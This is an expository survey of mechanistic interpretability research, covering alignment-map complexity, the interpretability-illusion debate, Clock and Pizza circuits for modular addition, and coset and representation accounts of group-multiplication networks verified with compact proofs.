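An IIA of 100% from the eight-layer map doesn't show whether the model can do the task. The simplest map that works gets less complex as the model learns, so its complexity gives some information about the model's ability. The equality networks followed the same pattern.

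A linear map can miss information that a network stores non-linearly, but an unrestricted map can find any algorithm in any network. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Between these extremes, greater accuracy requires a more complex map, and there is no principled rule for how much complexity to allow.

### Swaps that work through an unused path

Linear maps have a difficulty of their own. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that a swap can produce the predicted output through a part of the network that is normally inactive. Their toy network has one input x and three hidden units:

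- H₁ = x
- H₂ = 0
- H₃ = x
- output = 2H₂ + H₃

The network copies its input, and only H₃ carries the signal. H₁ varies with x, but the output ignores it. H₂ could affect the output but never varies. We can nevertheless change the output by swapping the sum H₁ + H₂, while keeping the difference H₁ − H₂ from the base:

| Run | H₁ | H₂ | H₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
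| Source, x = 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Base with the source's H₃ | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Base with the source's H₁ + H₂ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Base with the source's H₁ and H₂ | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Swapping the sum gives 5, as if we had found where the network stores x, but H₃ still has its old value. This result is misleading because the swap took the change in x from H₁, where it has no effect on the output, and put half of it into H₂, which has a double effect. In the last row, swapping the full values of both units leaves the output at 1.

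Makelov and colleagues expect the same thing to be common in transformers. Transformers alternate attention layers with small feed-forward networks called MLPs, and each adds its result to a running total called the residual stream. An MLP's hidden units affect the residual stream only through a matrix with fewer outputs than inputs, so many combinations of their activations have no effect. If an earlier part of the model passes a feature to a later part, the MLPs in between are likely to contain a direction like H₁ + H₂. Makelov and colleagues report such directions in GPT-2 on the name task and in the recall of facts. They also found a direction for name position in the residual stream that they consider genuine, and supported it with further experiments on how the model uses it.

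In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They argue that there is no reason to expect activations in ordinary runs to be orthogonal to directions that later layers ignore. On their view, what Makelov and colleagues found is therefore a fact about the network's geometry, and a good method should be able to discover it.

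Wu and colleagues also object to Makelov and colleagues' test for illusions. The test splits a direction into a part that affects later layers and a part that doesn't, then swaps only the part that does. If most of the effect disappears, the direction counts as illusory. But even H₃, the correct answer in the toy network, has a part that doesn't affect the output, because raising H₂ by 1 and lowering H₃ by 2 leaves the output unchanged. Wu and colleagues calculate that swapping only the other part of H₃ gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would wrongly count H₃ as illusory.

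That result depends on the length of the direction. The used part is shorter than the original, and the figure of 1.8 comes from leaving it short. According to Wu and colleagues, the code for the original experiments stretches it back to length 1. They expect this to strengthen their objection, but repeating the swap with the stretched direction gives an output of 5, so H₃ passes. The misleading direction also gives 5 when stretched, because in a network with a single output the used part always points the same way. Without stretching, the misleading direction gives 2.6. Both directions therefore fail the test without stretching and pass with it, so neither version identifies the bad one in this network.

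The evidence from GPT-2 is also weaker than it appears. When Wu and colleagues searched for name position with DAS, IIA was 70% in the residual stream after the ninth of the model's 12 layers, but only 4% in the hidden units of the MLP. Makelov and colleagues had reported similarly low IIA for the MLPs, but they relied mainly on a different measure, the average reduction in the gap between the model's scores for the two names. One of their directions reduced this gap by 46.7% but seldom changed the model's answer. Its IIA was only 4.2%, so anyone who required a high IIA would have rejected it.

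In the factual recall experiment, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, for example to change one landmark's location to another's. Wu and colleagues point out that this matches the trivial description "return the source's answer", and that a direction fitted to one pair would probably fail on others. They recommend fitting on many examples and testing on different ones.

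These objections weaken the evidence that misleading directions are a practical problem in GPT-2. They don't remove the problem itself, because the misleading swap in the toy network works for every pair of inputs (an IIA of 100%). The two groups agree on the arithmetic but disagree about what a successful swap shows. The swap proves that we can control the output by changing H₁ + H₂. To test the claim that the network itself uses H₁ + H₂ to pass on x, we also need the whole-unit swap, and its result contradicts that claim. The dispute seems to have been productive, since Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, also co-wrote the 2024 conference version of the original paper.

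### Choosing between explanations

Restricting the alignment map is the most direct response to the theorem. With linear maps, the algorithm no longer fits every network, and IIA on the name task rises at about the time the model learns the task. Under Sun and Toneva's definition from the first section, a claim that a network implements an algorithm already specifies the class of maps. But if a search limited to linear maps fails, the network may still store the variable non-linearly, as some recurrent networks seem to do with sequences. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps for the name task but say they cannot justify this formally. In some cases, the linear map's IIA was higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that the map had learned part of the task itself.

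Restricting the map's complexity also doesn't solve the other two problems, because the misleading direction in the toy network is linear and the alignments in the XOR networks used whole units, the simplest kind of map. Comparing maps of the same complexity in trained and untrained networks of the same size is more useful. If the IIA is the same in both networks, the trained network's score is not evidence that the network learned anything.

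Testing on held-out inputs helps only if they differ enough from the training inputs. Sutter and colleagues measured every IIA on held-out swaps, and the untrained language models still scored 100%. When they used one set of names for training and another for testing, IIA was low. The map had apparently learned how to handle particular names, which an ordinary random split does not reveal. This kind of test is impossible for XOR because it has only four inputs, and adding noise to them does not create new cases.

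Méloux and colleagues recommend checking an explanation against several criteria, an approach they borrow from cognitive neuroscience. In their own examples, a swap would rule out at least one of the two readings in the table, although both fit ordinary runs perfectly. Preferring simpler explanations helps less. It favours the short XOR formula over the long one, whose last step is redundant, but Méloux and colleagues found that it still left more than one candidate. They also doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to dismiss an otherwise different explanation.

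Alternatively, we can stop expecting a single explanation. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe a system by different quantities but make identical predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient. Méloux and colleagues suggest that explanations of networks could coexist in the same way if they are useful for prediction or control, and they interpret Wu and colleagues' defence of DAS this way. This is reasonable for the XOR formulas that differ only by negation, since they make the same predictions about every possible swap, but not for the two readings of the XOR circuit, since they predict different outputs when someone changes a single unit and at most one of those predictions can be right.

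## Modular addition: whether two circuits are one algorithm

The XOR networks fitted several algorithms at once. Modular addition raises the reverse problem, because researchers have disagreed about whether the same trained networks use two algorithms or one.

Modular addition is addition that wraps around. On a 12-hour clock, a meeting that starts at 10 and lasts 3 hours ends at 1, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. In general, a + b modulo p is the remainder after dividing a + b by p. The networks receive a and b as symbols, with no information about their size or order. They give each of the p possible answers a score, called a logit, and output the answer with the highest logit.

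### Two ways to add on a circle

Such a network first converts each number into an embedding, a list of values that it learns in training. The embeddings often form circles. On each circle, the number a is at the angle wa, so its coordinates are (cos wa, sin wa). The angle w is 360° × k ÷ p, where the frequency k is the whole number of times that the numbers from 0 to p − 1 wind around the circle. A clock face has p = 12 and k = 1, so w is 30°.

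The first method, called the Clock, adds the two angles by multiplying coordinates:

- cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb
- sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

For 10 and 3, the coordinates are (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1), and the formulas give (0.87, 0.5). This is the position of 1 on the clock face. To score a candidate answer c, the network multiplies these coordinates by those of c and adds the products:

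Clock logit = cos w(a + b) · cos wc + sin w(a + b) · sin wc = cos(w(a + b − c))

The result is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other.

The second method, called the Pizza, needs no multiplication of one input by the other. It takes the midpoint between the two embeddings:

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The midpoint lies on a line through the centre, at half the angle of the answer. Pairs with the same answer have midpoints on the same line, but sometimes on opposite sides of the centre. For example, 10 + 3 and 5 + 8 both equal 1 modulo 12, and their midpoints are at 15° and 195°. Each answer therefore has two opposite slices of the circle, which give the method its name.

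The network still has to double the angle and ignore which side the midpoint is on. Absolute values do both, because |cos t| − |sin t| is never more than 0.17 away from cos 2t, and two ReLU units can compute an absolute value. Applied to the midpoint, this gives roughly |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b). The same calculation with the axes turned by 45° gives the matching sine. Comparing with c as before, we get

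Pizza logit = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre:

| Sum modulo 12 | Clock logit of the right answer | Pizza logit of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 = 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle and every answer gets a logit of 0. The same happens for 2 + 8 and 3 + 9, so a Pizza network with one circle produces the same logits for all three sums, even though their answers differ.

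### Measuring the difference

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, introduced the distinction. Nanda and colleagues had earlier found the Clock in a transformer, and Zhong and colleagues wanted to know whether similar networks always learn it. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59. Their Model B had ordinary attention, which can multiply one input by the other. Model A had constant attention, which can only add the embeddings. The two models scored very differently on tests designed to separate the methods:

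| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles left | 91.4% | 100% |

Gradient symmetricity compares a logit's response to small changes in the embedding of a with its response to small changes in the embedding of b. In the Pizza, the logit depends only on the sum of the embeddings, so the two responses are identical. In the Clock, the effect of changing either embedding depends on the other, so the two responses usually differ.

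Distance irrelevance measures how much the right answer's logit varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to its variation over all pairs. It is 0 if the logit depends only on the difference, as in a Pizza with exact circles. For an exact Clock it is undefined, because the right answer always has the same logit, which makes the ratio zero divided by zero. Model B's high value therefore comes from variation that the Clock formula doesn't predict. Zhong and colleagues noticed this variation when they isolated Model B's circles, and found that it depended on a + b. They suspect the last step of the Clock is imprecise.

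They also compared the two formulas directly with Model A's logits. They kept one circle at a time, removed the rest of the embedding, and recorded the logits of all 59 answers for all 3,481 input pairs. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance on each of three circles, and the Clock formula about 75%. Because the formulas differ by only one factor, the Clock formula would explain about 80% even if the logits followed the Pizza formula exactly, so the 75% isn't evidence that Model A partly uses the Clock algorithm.

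With only one circle, Model A was right on 32.8% of pairs, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b. Using several circles can prevent these failures because two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. Model A's three main circles had frequencies 17, 3 and 44. For the pair 0 and 26, the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| is only 0.03 on the first circle but 0.53 and 0.34 on the other two.

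Model A also had three weaker circles at twice these frequencies, where pairs of numbers that are nearly opposite on the main circles land close together. With all six circles, it made no errors. For the main three alone, Zhong and colleagues report an accuracy of 91.4% in one place and 99.7% in another, and do not explain the difference.

Zhong and colleagues then trained networks with mixtures of constant and learned attention. As the share of learned attention rose, scores switched fairly sharply from Pizza-like to Clock-like. Wider networks switched at a higher share, so they tried very wide networks with fully learned attention and, after several attempts, found a Pizza. In another network with learned attention, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and then faded. The architecture therefore makes one method more likely but doesn't determine which one a network learns, and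 some networks may combine the two.

The classification also leaves out many networks. Zhong and colleagues found that only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task had circular embeddings by their criterion. In the others, they saw lines and more complicated curves.

### From single neurons to a common algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and the Pizza are two implementations of one algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese remainder theorem.

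The exact theorem applies when the modulus is a product of numbers with no common factor, such as 91 = 7 × 13. The remainders after division by 7 and by 13 determine any number below 91. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the first restricts the number to 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and the second to 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. Each list is a coset, a set of numbers that differ by multiples of a fixed step. We can add two numbers modulo 91 by adding their remainders modulo 7 and modulo 13 separately, then finding the number that is in both of the resulting cosets.

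This can't work for 59 because 59 is prime. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use looser sets instead, and build their description in four levels.

The lowest level is the single hidden unit, or neuron. A "simple neuron" adds a wave in a to a wave in b, both of the same frequency:

- input to the neuron = cos(w(a − s)) + cos(w(b − t))
- its weight to answer c = a positive constant × cos(w(c − s − t))

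The phases s and t are the inputs to which the neuron responds most strongly, and it then gives most support to their sum.

To compare neurons of different frequencies, McCracken and colleagues relabel the numbers. Model A's third circle, for example, has a frequency of 44, which modulo 59 is the same as 15 in the opposite direction. Because 15 × 4 = 60, which is one more than 59, moving from a to a + 4 shifts the wave by only 1/59 of a cycle. If we list the numbers in steps of four (0, 4, 8, … , 56, 1, 5, …), the wave with 15 peaks becomes a wave with one. Addition still works on the relabelled numbers, because multiplying a and b by the same constant multiplies their sum by that constant.

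After this remapping, a neuron from Model A, one from Model B and one from an MLP without attention look almost the same when plotted with b fixed at 5. The plot would look the same even if the neurons combined a and b differently, because the Clock's cos w(a + b) is also a single wave in a when b is fixed. Each frequency also needs its own remapping, with steps of 7 for frequency 17 and 20 for frequency 3, so no single remapping simplifies the whole network.

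Better evidence comes from fitting the waves over all pairs and replacing the real neurons with them. McCracken and colleagues did this for ten networks at each combination of learning rate and regularisation strength, with one to four layers. In most settings, simple waves could replace the neurons in every layer of the MLPs without lowering accuracy. In transformers, this worked for the first layer, but later layers also needed waves in a + b, the form the Clock produces. McCracken and colleagues also trained 500 networks for each of three architectures at each of four widths, and found that simple neurons fit better as width increases.

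The second level groups neurons that share a frequency into a cluster. With neurons of many different phases, the cluster as a whole can support any answer, and McCracken and colleagues model its contribution as

cluster's support for c = constant × cos(w(a + b − c))

The third level replaces this wave with an approximate coset, the set of numbers within a chosen number of steps of a centre. For frequency 15 and the answer 26, the steps lead to 22 and 30, then 18 and 34, and so on. The support is positive up to 14 steps away in each direction, which covers 29 of the 59 possible answers. If the frequency shares a factor with the modulus, some numbers get exactly equal support and form true cosets. For example, with frequency 11 and modulus 66, numbers with the same remainder after division by 6 are equivalent.

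At the fourth level, a network adds up the clusters' support for each answer and chooses the answer with the highest total. With frequencies 17, 3 and 15 and equal weights, the right answer gets 3, and the wrong answer with the highest total, which is 20 away from the right one, gets 1.94.

| Level | Description | Discarded since the previous level |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | A wave in a plus a wave in b | Weaker waves of other frequencies |
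| Cluster | One wave over the answers, with its peak at a + b | The phases of the neurons |
| Approximate coset | The answers near a + b in steps of a certain size | How much support each answer gets |
| Algorithm | "Choose the answer that the clusters jointly support most" | Which frequencies the network uses |

### Predictions that survive and predictions that don't

The abstract description leads to at least one prediction that doesn't depend on the type of circuit. McCracken and colleagues estimate how many random frequencies are enough to separate the right answer from the others. For an even chance that the right answer outscores every other by more than 16% of the top score, they need slightly more than the natural logarithm of the modulus, which is about 4 for a modulus of 59 and 8 for 4,000. This is a rough guide, not a strict bound, because the derivation uses an approximation to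 the cosine that is poor far from its peak. In their experiments, with moduli of up to about 5,000, the number of frequencies closely followed a logarithmic curve in Clocks, Pizzas and MLPs.

MLPs with one hidden layer and no learned embedding are an exception, as they use all the available frequencies (29 for modulus 59). McCracken and colleagues found that adding a learned embedding or another layer sharply reduces the number of frequencies, but they don't know why.

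The link to the Chinese remainder theorem has less support. If networks were approximating the theorem, we might expect them to prefer frequencies that give exact cosets. Networks trained on modulus 66 did, and McCracken and colleagues count this as strong evidence for their account. But 100,000 MLPs trained on modulus 91 used all frequencies about equally often, as networks did for the prime modulus 89. McCracken and colleagues count this as evidence too, because it suggests that networks do the same thing for prime and composite moduli. Their account therefore doesn't predict whether networks will prefer frequencies that give exact cosets.

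McCracken and colleagues' theorem that neurons activate only on approximate cosets also adds little to the claim that neurons are waves. After remapping, any such wave is positive on one unbroken stretch of numbers, and any unbroken stretch is an approximate coset by their definition. They acknowledge that every sinusoidal function satisfies the theorem.

The clearest loss is the Pizza's weakness on nearly opposite inputs, because the cluster formula has no factor that depends on a − b. Two sums with the answer 26 show the effect, again with three equally weighted circles:

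| Sum | Cluster formula: right answer | Cluster formula: best wrong answer | Pizza formula: right answer | Pizza formula: best wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 + 13 | 3.00 | 1.94 | 3.00 | 1.94 |
| 0 + 26 | 3.00 | 1.94 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

The cluster formula predicts that a network is equally confident about both sums. With the Pizza formula, the gap between the right answer and the best wrong one shrinks from 1.06 to 0.07 for the second sum, so a small disturbance could produce an error. Predicting where Model A would fail after losing a circle would require the Pizza formula.

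We can find the step at which the prediction disappears. If a neuron has the same phase s for both inputs, its input is

cos(w(a − s)) + cos(w(b − s)) = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w((a + b)/2 − s))

If a neuron's two phases are equal, its input contains the Pizza's factor, so opposite inputs cancel in every neuron of the cluster. If the phases differ, some neurons still respond to opposite inputs. On the clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite, but a neuron with phases 1 and 7 receives its maximum input of 2 for the pair (1, 7). Averaging over a very large cluster of ReLU neurons with evenly spread phases gives a multiple of the Pizza logit if each neuron's two phases are equal, and a multiple of the Clock logit if they are independent. The difference between the two formulas is therefore present in the neuron-level description but missing from the cluster-level one, which omits the phases.

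Equal phases are common in practice. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a network of 512 ReLU units on addition modulo 23, with the two inputs added before they reached the units. Each unit learned one frequency, and its output phase was twice its input phase, as the simple neuron requires when s = t. The phases of units with the same frequency were spread evenly, so the units' errors cancelled as in a majority vote.

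He and colleagues prove that a network whose units square their input, instead of using ReLU, approximates a "flawed indicator function" of the right answer. For these units, the same averaging gives the factor cos²(w(a − b)/2). When summed over all frequencies, the logits peak at a + b but also have peaks half as high at 2a and 2b, which would explain the word "flawed".

### Looking again at the Clock network

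*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* allows for different circuits that implement the common algorithm. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that the circuits are also the same. They downloaded Models A and B and examined the inputs to all the neurons that share a frequency, taken together. In both models, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation, and the points filled a disc, as the Pizza's midpoints do. The neurons of Model B, the supposed Clock, were also most active when a and b were close together.

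Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that clusters of simple neurons produce this disc when the two phases are equal. When the phases are independent, the points form a torus (the surface of a ring), which needs four dimensions here. MLPs that receive the two embeddings side by side form the torus. The Clock's circle is impossible under the theorem's assumptions, and the researchers conclude that it does not occur naturally.

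To check this on a larger sample, they trained 703 networks of each of four types, according to their appendix, and recorded the pair (a, b) that activated each neuron most. In transformers with constant and with learned attention, most of these pairs lay near the line a = b. On a scale where 0 means identical, the gap between the distributions of these pairs was 0.02 to 0.03 between the two types of transformer, and 0.17 to 0.21 between either of them and the side-by-side MLPs.

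Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' retest of Zhong and colleagues' own measures gave less uniform results. The two types of transformer overlapped on both measures, so neither always identifies the type. The gap between the types was about 0.2 on distance irrelevance and about 0.77 on gradient symmetricity. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues label the larger gap a very strong difference, although their text describes the distance as small. They also report that some neurons in transformers with learned attention contain an additional wave in a + b. Learned attention therefore changes the computation, though less than a complete switch from Pizza to Clock would.

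The side-by-side MLPs help explain the disagreement because they have no attention, yet they have high distance irrelevance and low gradient symmetricity, like a Clock. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues infer that the measures detect whether the phases are equal. "Clock" has meant both a pattern of logits and a way of producing it by multiplication, and a network can have the pattern without the multiplication. Zhong and colleagues defined the Pizza by its logit pattern rather than its exact circuit, so finding similar neurons in Model B doesn't refute their classification, though it weakens the claim that Model B adds angles by multiplying in its attention layer.

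Swapping activations, as in the hierarchical equality experiments, would test that claim more directly than the published evidence, which consists mainly of fitted waves, gradients and the geometry of activations. The sums 13 + 13 and 0 + 26 have the same answer. If the attention layer outputs only the angle of the sum, we could swap its output between the two runs without changing the logits. If it outputs a midpoint, the logits for 13 + 13 should shrink after the swap.

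Whether the two models use the same algorithm also depends on the description, as in the first section. Both fit "add the support from several frequencies and choose the answer with the most support", within the tolerance of the fits. A description that also gives the logits of nearly opposite pairs does not fit both, because Model A's logits depend strongly on a − b and Model B's do not.

### Idealised waves that outperform the network

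All these accounts treat the learned weights as clean waves. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, a single-author preprint, tested this in ReLU MLPs with 256 hidden units, trained on 30% of the pairs modulo 97. The input weights were closer to square waves, which jump between a high and a low value, than to cosines. The phases still followed the same rule as in McCracken and colleagues' simple neurons, with the output phase equal to the sum of the two input phases.

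Swaroop read off each neuron's frequency and phases and replaced its weights with perfect waves, square for the inputs and cosine for the outputs. In networks trained on correct data, this barely changed accuracy on unseen pairs, from 99.98% to 99.92%. In networks trained on data where Swaroop had replaced 30% of the answers with random wrong ones, it raised accuracy on unseen pairs from 0.40%, which is less than the 1% expected from guessing, to 95.8%.

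Swaroop concludes that networks can contain most of the algorithm before they generalise, and that later training refines it. This is plausible, since the frequencies and phases came from the trained weights. But the perfect waves mispredict the networks' outputs on at least 95.4% of unseen pairs. Omlin and Giles's automata had the same weakness, though they outperformed their networks by much less.

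It is also unclear why training produces these waves at all. He et al. prove that frequencies compete within each neuron, and that the winner depends on the random starting weights. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that this analysis assumes from the start that waves are the right way to decompose the weights. Showing that waves can perform modular addition doesn't show that training must produce them, so the paper tries to derive the waves from the distribution of the training data.

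## Group multiplication: testing an explanation by proof

Addition modulo p is one case of multiplication in a finite group. Researchers who trained networks on other groups again proposed two different algorithms for the same kind of network. Their disagreement led to a stricter way to test an explanation, by checking whether it helps prove that the network is accurate on every input.

### Six reorderings of three objects

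There are six ways to reorder three objects, A, B and C, in a row. We can leave them alone, swap the first two, swap the last two, swap the outer two, move the first object to the end, or move the last one to the front. Doing one reordering and then another always has the same effect as one of these six. For example, swapping the first two and then the last two turns ABC into BAC and then into BCA, which is the same as moving the first object to the end.

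These six reorderings form a group. A group is a collection with a rule for combining any two members into a member of the collection, where bracketing a longer combination differently doesn't change the result. One member, the identity, changes nothing, and every member has an inverse that undoes it. Mathematicians call this combining "multiplication", although the order can matter. For example, starting from ABC, swapping the first two objects and then the last two gives BCA, but swapping the last two first gives CAB.

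The main networks in this research learn multiplication in the group S₅, which consists of the 120 reorderings of five objects. Each input is a pair of reorderings, represented as arbitrary symbols, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. The networks give each of the 120 possible products a logit. Each unit in their single hidden layer adds a number that depends on the first reordering to a number that depends on the second, and applies ReLU to the sum.

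### Matrices or cosets

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that these networks multiply matrices. If we put A, B and C at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each reordering is a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which a 2 × 2 matrix can describe. Multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix of the combined reordering. A set of matrices with this property is a representation of the group.

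On this account, the network looks up a matrix for each input, multiplies the two, and multiplies the result by the inverse of each candidate answer's matrix. The candidate's logit is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the final matrix. If the candidate is right, the final matrix is the identity, which has the highest possible trace. In the triangle example, the trace is 2 for the identity, 0 for a reflection and −1 for a rotation. For addition modulo p, the matrices are rotations of a circle and the method becomes the Clock.

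Chughtai and colleagues examined one S₅ network in detail. It used two representations, a "standard" one with 4 × 4 matrices and a "sign" that records whether a reordering takes an even or odd number of swaps. Their evidence came from every stage of the network:

- The traces of these two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits.
- The input weights used only 17 of 120 possible directions, one for each of the 16 entries of a standard matrix and one for the sign.
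- Removing the part of the hidden layer that matched the product's standard matrix raised the loss (the error that training minimises) from about 0.000002 to 7.55. Random guessing gives about 4.8. Removing the parts that matched the two separate inputs made no difference.

They found similar patterns in two architectures trained on seven groups, although the choice of representations varied from one training run to the next.

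In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network and concluded that it tracks where objects go. The second reordering moves the object in one particular place to the last place, so an object ends up last exactly when the first reordering puts it in that particular place. For example, if we start with A, B, C and swap the first two objects, A moves to the second place. Swapping the last two objects then moves A to the last place.

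A hidden unit can check this by subtraction. If the three places are labelled 1, 0 and −1, the unit subtracts the label of the place where A went from the label of the place that fills the last position. The result is zero if the places match. If it is positive, the unit is active and A cannot be last. Another unit with the opposite signs can detect negative results, as in the |a − b| network.

The unit's input from the first reordering depends only on where A goes, so it is the same for every reordering in a coset. The previous section described cosets of numbers, but every group has them. A subgroup is a smaller group inside the group, such as the two reorderings that leave A in first place. If we follow each of these with a swap of the first two objects, we get the two reorderings that move A to second place, which form a coset of this subgroup.

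Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆, the 720 reorderings of six objects. They compared each unit with every subgroup (156 for S₅ and 1,455 for S₆). By their measure, more than 99.2% of units showed the coset pattern, and most of these were almost perfectly constant on each coset. Deleting the units without the pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks.

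Stander and colleagues also changed the networks in ways that should affect performance if the units detect matching places. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing both left it at 100%. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which detects mismatches in both directions, lowered the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. They argue that the matrix account does not predict this improvement.

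The fit between traces and logits cannot settle the dispute. Stander and colleagues prove that counting the cosets a candidate shares with the right answer gives scores that correlate with the trace. In the triangle example, the trace is always one less than the number of objects that the candidate and the right answer put in the same place. A network could therefore produce these logits by counting matches, without multiplying matrices.

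### The structure that both accounts missed

In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) combined the two accounts. (They are a different team from the Wu and colleagues who defended DAS.) They started from the fact that the triangle's matrices always move corners to corners. They call a set of vectors that a representation only rearranges a ρ-set, after ρ, the usual symbol for a representation. For the standard representation of S₅, the smallest such set consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

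Each unit measures how far one of these vectors lies along a fixed direction after the reordering moves it. This measurement is a weighted sum of matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues found. It depends only on where the vector ends up, so it is constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues found. Wu and colleagues prove that any unit input with both properties has this form.

Both earlier accounts described single units fairly well, but not how the units fit together. For every combination of object and final place, a complete circuit has a unit or several units that add up to one such unit. All combinations have equal weight, and all units measure along the same direction, which means they use the same labels for the places.

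For three objects this takes nine units. Suppose an active unit lowers the logit of every answer that puts its object in its place, by the amount of its activation, and raises all other logits by half that amount. When we swap the first two objects and then the last two, three units are active: "A first" at 1, "C first" at 2 and "C last" at 1. The resulting logits differ slightly from the traces:

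| Answer | Active units that count against it | Logit | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCA (right) | None | 2 | 2 |
| ACB | A first | 0.5 | 0 |
| BAC | C last | 0.5 | 0 |
| CBA | C first | −1 | 0 |
| CAB | C first | −1 | −1 |
| ABC | A first, C last | −1 | −1 |

The traces explain 80% of the variance in these logits, although the units only subtract labels. So a similar fit, such as the 84.8% in the S₅ network, is weak evidence that a network multiplies matrices.

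Other inputs activate other units, but always three of them, with activations of 1, 1 and 2, and the right answer always leads by 1.5. The pattern holds because the nine units together compare each label with each label exactly once, whatever the inputs are. If the units used different labels, the lead could change from one input to the next. Wu and colleagues call this symmetry bi-equivariance. It lets us check one input instead of all 36.

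Their account also explains a result that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. S₅ has two representations with 4 × 4 matrices, but networks learned the standard one much more often. The standard representation's smallest ρ-set has five vectors, so a complete circuit needs 25 units. The other representation's smallest ρ-set has ten vectors, so a complete circuit needs 100. Across all the representations, learning frequency followed the size of the smallest ρ-set rather than the size of the matrices.

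Wu and colleagues then repeated the coset interventions on networks trained on addition modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are zero alone and the whole group, so the coset explanation cannot apply. Every intervention still changed performance in the same direction as before. The improvement from replacing ReLU with the absolute value can also be explained without cosets. ReLU(t) equals t/2 + |t|/2, and in a complete circuit the t/2 terms cancel. Switching to |t| therefore approximately doubles the logits, which lowers the loss of any network that is already nearly always right.

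### From explanation to guarantee

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes testing an explanation by turning it into a program, called a verifier, that reads the network's weights and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The bound has to be valid even if the explanation is false, so the verifier must check any part of the explanation it relies on. The record of the verifier's calculations is a proof of the bound, so a faster verifier gives a shorter proof.

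Two verifiers can be built without an explanation of the network. One runs the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes far too long for a large network. The other always returns 0% as a lower bound on accuracy, which is quick and correct but useless. A good explanation should make it possible to get a bound close to the exact accuracy in much less time than checking every input.

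The verifier that Wu and colleagues wrote for group networks works in four steps:

1. Build an ideal network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Find the right answer's lead in the ideal network. Because of the symmetry, one input is enough.
3. Calculate from the weights how far the real network's logits could be from the ideal ones.
4. Count the inputs on which this distance is too small to cancel the lead.

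With the nine-unit network as the ideal, the right answer leads by 1.5. If the verifier can show that no logit of the real network differs from the ideal by more than 0.5, the right answer still leads by at least 0.5, and the accuracy bound is 100%. If it can only show that no logit differs by more than 1, the bound is 0%, even if the real network never makes a mistake, because the right answer's logit could be 1 lower and a wrong answer's 1 higher.

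If the explanation is wrong, the ideal network is far from the real one, and the possible error exceeds the lead. If it is vague, for example because it leaves out the fact that all units use the same labels, the verifier has to either check many more inputs, which makes the proof long, or assume the least favourable labels, which makes the bound weak.

A compact proof covers the network itself, unlike Michaud and colleagues' proof about binary addition. But it only concerns accuracy, so it does not measure how well an explanation predicts the network's mistakes.

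### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tried this on transformers that read a list of four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Four was the longest length for which they could still check every possible list, about 16.8 million in total. They trained 151 networks, each with one attention head and no MLP, and the average accuracy was 99.92%.

The explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to, and that the order of the list hardly matters. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. In the list 10, 12, 5, 11, the number 12 receives about 73% of the attention, which gives it the highest logit.

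They wrote 102 proof strategies that used this explanation to different degrees. One checked every list, one was "cubic" (its length grows with the cube of the number of possible values, here 64), and 100 were shorter still. These are the averages over the 151 networks for some of them:

| Strategy | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
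| Cubic | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without regrouping terms | 2 million | 34.9% |
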